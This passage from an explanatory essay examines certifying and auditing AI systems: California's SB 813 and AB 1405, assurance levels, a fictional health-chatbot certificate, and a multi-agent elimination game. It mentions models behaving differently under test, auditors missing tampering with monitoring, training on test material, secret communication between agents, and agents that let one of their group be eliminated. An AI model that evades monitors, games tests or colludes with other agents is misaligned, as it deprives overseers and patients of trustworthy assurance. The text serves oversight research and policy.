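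California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of companies' assessments, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An official who reads that a model "poses no significant biological risk" may be unable to tell whether the testers spent a month or an afternoon on it. Auditors in Illinois should be able to find this out starting in 2028.

Several of the report's contributors have a stake in the subject. Since working on the report, one has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another contributor works for Transluce, one of the evaluators OpenAI has hired. They know the field well, but most of them work for organisations that the approach would regulate, hire or put in charge.

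The evidence that such laws produce will also depend on what they require companies to report. If companies have to report only on catastrophic risks, in five years legislators will know more about models and weapons but will have learned very little about patients who put off seeing a doctor because a chatbot reassured them.

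## What would a certificate have to show?

A clinic manager choosing a health chatbot can't repeat months of testing and may not have time to read the testers' reports. She could ask for a certificate instead.

Certification starts with the criteria, which have to be public before anyone applies. For example, the chatbot might have to ask about the warning signs of a heart attack in at least 99% of conversations about chest pain. The certifier must be able to judge the evidence and have no stake in the outcome, and many schemes require an accreditation body to confirm both. The company and the certifier agree on exactly which version and use of the chatbot the certificate will cover. The certifier then gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and decides whether to grant the certificate.

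A certificate also needs an expiry date, surveillance and a way to withdraw it. Surveillance means checking, while the certificate is valid, that the chatbot still meets the criteria. Without it, the certificate describes only the chatbot as it was when tested. Surveillance is of little use if the certifier can't withdraw the certificate after a bad result.

A company can sell an uncertified chatbot unless a law or a customer requires a certificate. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the law should require testing and auditing for the most advanced models. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislature, quotes him comparing these models to aircraft and calling for their release to be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. The clinics could impose a similar requirement on a small scale by refusing to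 buy a chatbot without a certificate.

### Certified company, certified auditor or certified chatbot?

A salesperson might truthfully tell the clinics that a certified company made the chatbot, that a state-designated auditor tested it, or that the chatbot itself holds a certificate. These claims sound alike, but only the last means that the chatbot met a standard.

| Object | What the certifier examines | What the clinics learn about the chatbot |
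|---|---|---|
| Management system, under ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI | The company has a process for finding and handling problems |
| Auditor, as under California's SB 813 | The auditor's skills, methods and independence | Whoever tested the chatbot is probably competent |
| Model or deployed system | Test results, safeguards and effects in use | This version met the criteria in the stated setting |

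A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. That makes the certificates more trustworthy, but the certifier still doesn't have to attack the chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways that even an accurate certificate for a single product can mislead. A company may submit its best-behaved product when another with looser settings is riskier. It may also change the product's instructions, filters or tools after the test. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a chatbot may refuse to discuss a lethal dose in one conversation but reveal the pieces of the answer over several others. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole.

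Their argument is strong for a leading developer, whose internal models may be more dangerous than anything it sells. The clinics are asking only about one chatbot in one setting. A certificate for the deployed system would suit them better, as long as the certifier also checks how the company controls changes to it.

### California's laws on AI auditors

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure those risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether they have expert staff, manage conflicts of interest and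 are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also have a procedure for suspending or ending a designation, for example after false statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

Under this law, the state does not endorse any AI system, and the agency must publish a statement saying so. Developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the bill's framework as voluntary.

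An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Like OpenAI's outside assessors, the IVO still hopes for repeat work.

The law also affects lawsuits over harm from AI. An audit of the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose the chatbot tells a man who is having a heart attack to wait until morning, and he sues. The company could point to its audit, and his lawyer could reply that the auditors looked only at conversations in English. A court would have to consider both points.

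An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have gone much further. Private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A certificate from a lenient body would have been very valuable to a careless developer. Dropping the presumption removed that danger but left developers with less reason to seek an audit.

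The July 2026 version would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI systems themselves. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the higher of two tiers would have covered whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, foreseeable misuse, the people it affects, and the severity and likelihood of harm. An assessor would have needed both red teaming and impact analysis to judge that. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise for every industry. The enacted law has no commission and no such standards. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

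Designated IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any changes in governance or funding that affect their independence. The law doesn't require them to report which products they assessed or how many failed, so legislators could read every report without learning whether any IVO had ever failed a product.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that attacked the chatbot and reported what it found would apparently not need to register unless its work included an audit of such controls.

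| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Designated IVO | Registered AI auditor |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for covered AI audits |
| What the auditor submits | Qualifications, methods and evidence that it meets the criteria | Business details, certifications, a description of its services and its operating procedure |
| Possible sanctions | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

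Registration alone is weak evidence of competence because there is no entry test, but AB 1405 does regulate the work. An audit report must include the scope, the results and their basis, suitable remedies, and whether the company followed its own safety procedures. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. A clinic manager would find that list useful, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company under audit.

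The law forbids registered auditors to audit their own work. They can't assign an audit to anyone who held a responsible job in the same area at the company during the previous 12 months, and nobody can seek a job there while working on the audit. An earlier draft, also reproduced by CalMatters, would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law doesn't, so someone could apply for a job at the company right after finishing a favourable audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

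In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards for both audits and auditors. That was a fair objection to making audits compulsory immediately, but also a good reason for the state to start deciding who is qualified to do them. Developers in Illinois will need auditors from January 2028.

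### A specimen certificate for the health chatbot

Neither law creates a certificate for the chatbot itself. The example below is an illustration, and all its details and results are fictional.

| Specimen certificate | Illustration only |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | |
| System | Version 3.2, including its model, instructions, filter and drug database, in clinics with a nurse on duty |
| Decision | Granted for English and Spanish, refused for Vietnamese |
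| Earlier applications | One, for version 3.1, which failed on misspelt messages |
| **Robustness** | |
| Claim A | A patient's relative with no medical training, one evening and internet access has at most a 1% chance of obtaining a lethal dose |
| Claim B | The chatbot asks about warning signs in at least 99% of conversations about chest pain |
| Testers' effort | For claim A, 300 untrained people spent one evening each, and ten experts spent two weeks |
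| Results for claim A | None of the 300 people succeeded (95% upper limit: 1%). The experts found one working attack after 46 hours. After a repair, it failed in all 3,000 further tries (upper limit: 0.1%) |
| Results for claim B | English: 8 failures in 2,000 conversations (95% interval: 0.2% to 0.8%). Spanish: 3 in 1,000 (0.1% to 0.9%). Vietnamese: 2 in 400 (0.1% to 1.8%) |
| Grader error | Clinicians read everything except the 3,000 repeated attacks. The program that graded those had caught 196 of 200 replies that clinicians judged harmful |
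| Elicitation | Without its safeguards, the model gave accurate lethal doses. The experts found 17 of 20 faults that the company had planted in a copy |
| Evaluation awareness | In English, the chatbot failed in 0.4% of real conversations and 0.3% of simulated ones. Telling it about the test made no measurable difference |
| Replication | A second team reread 500 conversations, disagreed with three verdicts and found no new attack in a week |
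| **Openness** | |
| Access | The first team read the chatbot's logs, settings and incident records, but could only query the underlying model |
| Payment | The company paid the first team a fixed fee, equal to 4% of the team's yearly income. The clinics chose and paid the second team |
| Withheld | Patients' details, for privacy, and the wording of the working attack, because it might work on other products. The clinics' safety officer read the full report |
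| Publication | Both teams may publish after 30 days without the company's approval |
| **Impact** | |
| Groups assessed | Patients by age and language, relatives who type for them, nurses, and people who only use the phone line |
| Harms accepted | At the limit for claim B, about one patient a month delays treatment for a heart attack, compared with an estimated three without the chatbot. At the limit for claim A, six people a year obtain a lethal dose |
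| Who accepted them | A panel of clinicians and patients who gain nothing from the launch |
| Monitoring | Clinicians read 800 conversations about chest pain a month, and the clinics' safety officer suspends the chatbot after more than eight failures |

The certificate lasts for 12 months at most. It lapses sooner if any of these things happens:

- The company changes the model, the instructions, the filter or the safety rules in the drug database.
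- A clinic offers the chatbot in another language or without a nurse on duty.
- The answers to a fixed set of weekly questions shift and the company can't explain why.
- Someone publishes a working attack and the company doesn't block it within 48 hours.
- The safety officer suspends the chatbot.
- The company refuses the certifier access that it had agreed to give.

A certificate needs intervals as well as percentages, as the Vietnamese result shows. The chatbot failed in 0.5% of Vietnamese conversations, barely more than the 0.4% in English. But clinicians read only 400 Vietnamese conversations, so the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. The certifier refused because there was too little evidence, not because the chatbot had done badly. If the observed rate stayed at 0.5%, clinicians would have to read about 1,600 conversations to bring the upper end of the interval below 1%.

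The refusal also leaves patients who write in Vietnamese without a chatbot at night until the company collects more evidence. Certifiers who count only the harm a product might do will tend to overlook this loss. The clinics could reduce it by offering those patients a phone line with an interpreter.

Companies will probably be most reluctant to publish the line on accepted harms. Its figures combine the limits in the claims with the earlier assumptions of 10,000 conversations about chest pain and 50 would-be poisoners a month. The true numbers could be much lower, but the panel has to decide whether it could accept these. Without this line, many readers would assume the accepted harm was zero.

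Claim A depends on who took part in the test. Volunteers who spend an evening pretending to be poisoners may give up sooner than someone who wants to poison a relative. The certifier could pay a prize for success, or treat the experts' 46 hours as a second measure of difficulty. Neither would fully remove the doubt, so the full report should discuss it.

### How sure should the certifier be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can give. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

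| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Usually weeks, with queries to several versions and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, company records and interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
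| AAL-3: high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The levels indicate how sure auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are inadequate, so a clinic manager who saw "AAL-3" on a brochure would still have to ask what the auditors concluded.

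The specimen certificate falls between the first two levels, because the team read internal records and tested for months but knew little about the underlying model's internals. At these prices, even an AAL-1 audit would cost a chatbot company with $5 million in yearly revenue 6% to 12% of that revenue. Companies of that size will need a cheaper option. Perhaps they could rely on the model developer's audit and pay only for tests of what they have added.

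In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They deliberately left open which level each use should require. The levels also don't specify how many failures are acceptable, so auditors need separate criteria.

### Certifying the rules around a model

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) bases certification on failure limits. The certificate applies to a deployment rule, which governs how several AI agents work together. To test a rule, an evaluator keeps the agents and their task the same, changes only the rule, and measures how the agents' behaviour changes.

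Chen tried this with a simple game. Three agents each have some resources and must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, the poorest agent drops out, or the richest, one chosen at random or one chosen by vote, depending on the rule. Under a fifth rule, nobody drops out until the end, when all three do if they still haven't reached the target. Dropping out represents consequences such as being shut down or given less computing power. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, covering 228 combinations of resources and targets.

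Changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. When the rule removed the poorest agent, the others often let it happen even though they could have prevented it. In a further experiment with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of one-round games when the instructions named it as the one at risk, but in only 22% when they didn't. Withholding this information protected the poorest agent less in three-round games, where it was eliminated 65% of the time, because the agents could work out the hidden rule from who was eliminated first.

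Chen would certify a rule only for a particular setting and model, and only if it stays within stated limits on how often the whole group fails and how often agents sacrifice one of their own when they could have avoided it. The certificate comes with a safety case that lists what could undermine it, such as secret communication between agents. The operator has to monitor the system and recertify it after changing the model, the instructions or the rule.

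The results give a reason to tie a certificate to a specific model. The rule that removes the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents eliminated on average, but the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% eliminated. If an operator certified the rule with Gemini 3 Pro and then switched to Claude Haiku 4.5, the certificate would no longer be evidence that the rule was safe.

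Real deployments are much more complicated than this game, and Chen recommends that others reuse the procedure rather than the numbers. The procedure also needs a rule on sample size, because it compares an estimated failure rate with the budget, and a low estimate from a few trials is weak evidence. Chen's main experiment had four to six games for each combination of model, setting and rule. If a group never failed in six games, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39%. A certifier should compare this upper limit with the budget, as in the specimen certificate. The clinics might need this kind of test if separate agents handled symptoms, bookings and prescriptions.

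### When the model changes every fortnight

Suppose a full test of the chatbot takes six weeks and the company makes an important change every two weeks. Every certificate would be out of date before the certifier could issue it. This is probably the most serious practical objection to certifying AI systems.

Brundage and colleagues think a certificate should be downgraded automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. They would check things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, look at new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically. Parts of this have precedents. Companies with information security certificates have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation organisations must apply to amend their approval if changes mean they no longer meet the requirements.

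Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody agrees yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new certification. Correcting a spelling mistake in the chatbot's instructions is probably harmless, but adding one sentence could stop it from asking about chest pain. In Chen's experiment, removing a single phrase from the instructions changed the agents' behaviour dramatically.

A strict rule could also discourage repairs. If every change to the filter ended the certificate, engineers who discovered an attack would have a reason to delay fixing it until the next scheduled test. The certifier could instead make the certificate provisional for two weeks while it repeated the tests that the repair might affect. The company could save less urgent changes for a few large releases a year. That would slow the company down, but a clinic has little need for frequent chatbot updates.

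### Training to the test and retaking it

Published criteria give developers a useful target as long as the certifier keeps its test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to view test material or train on it without the auditor's consent. Auditors could add distinctive made-up text to the test and later check whether a model has learned it.

Secret questions don't help if a company can keep taking the test until it passes. Suppose a chatbot reveals a lethal dose to 1% of people who spend an evening trying to get it to. It has about a 5% chance of not revealing one to any of the 300 testers. If the company applies ten times with fresh testers and doesn't change the chatbot, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Readers who see only the successful application wouldn't know about the others.

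Banning retakes would be unfair, because good products sometimes fail. If the chatbot's true rate were only 0.1%, it would still have about a 26% chance of failing the same test. A better rule would require a public register of every application, including those that companies withdraw partway through, and stronger evidence after a failure. The specimen certificate includes earlier applications for this reason.

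### Choosing a lenient certifier

An audit of a company's accounts works much like certification, because an outsider checks the evidence against published rules and investors rely on the conclusion. Financial auditing has struggled for decades with companies that choose lenient auditors and auditors who are lenient to win more work.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after it emerged that its accounts had concealed large debts. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved those accounts while also earning large consulting fees from Enron. A harsh audit could have cost Andersen both its auditing and its consulting income.

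Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could set standards, inspect finished audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

SB 813 contains only part of this reform. California's agency will be able to end an IVO's designation, but the law doesn't require it to inspect any of the IVO's audits, so the agency will mostly have to rely on complaints, annual reports and scandals. Randomly checking even one audit in twenty would help, as it would with Canada's low-scoring assessments.

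Sarbanes-Oxley also left companies paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues would go further for the two highest assurance levels. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. They also note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. This limit may be hard to meet in AI, which has few leading developers and few qualified auditors.

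More simply, the clinics could pool their money, choose the certifier themselves and bill whichever company wins the contract, whatever the certifier finds. The certifier would then depend on the clinics for future work. Clinics can have bad incentives too, for instance if they are desperate to save money on phone staff, but they would have to deal with any patients the chatbot harmed.

### What people read into a label

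The specimen certificate covers two claims, two languages and one version of the chatbot. A patient who sees "certified" on the screen will probably think it means "safe". A clinic manager could make a worse mistake by deciding that a certified chatbot no longer needs a nurse on duty. This would remove one of the conditions that made the chatbot acceptable, so the certificate would have increased the risk to patients.

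California's disclaimers may protect the state from this kind of misunderstanding, but they will do little for patients, who are unlikely to visit the agency's website. The certifier could prevent more confusion by banning badges from the patients' screen, and the company could use the space to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance. The manager's copy should put the refusal for Vietnamese and the need for a nurse first, in the largest type.

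Certificates can create false confidence, but without them the clinics would have to rely on the company's own brochure. Certifiers should therefore test their certificates as well as the products. They could show the specimen to 50 clinic managers and ask which patients it covers, what could make it lapse and how many people might still come to harm. If many thought it covered Vietnamese, the certifier would have to rewrite it.
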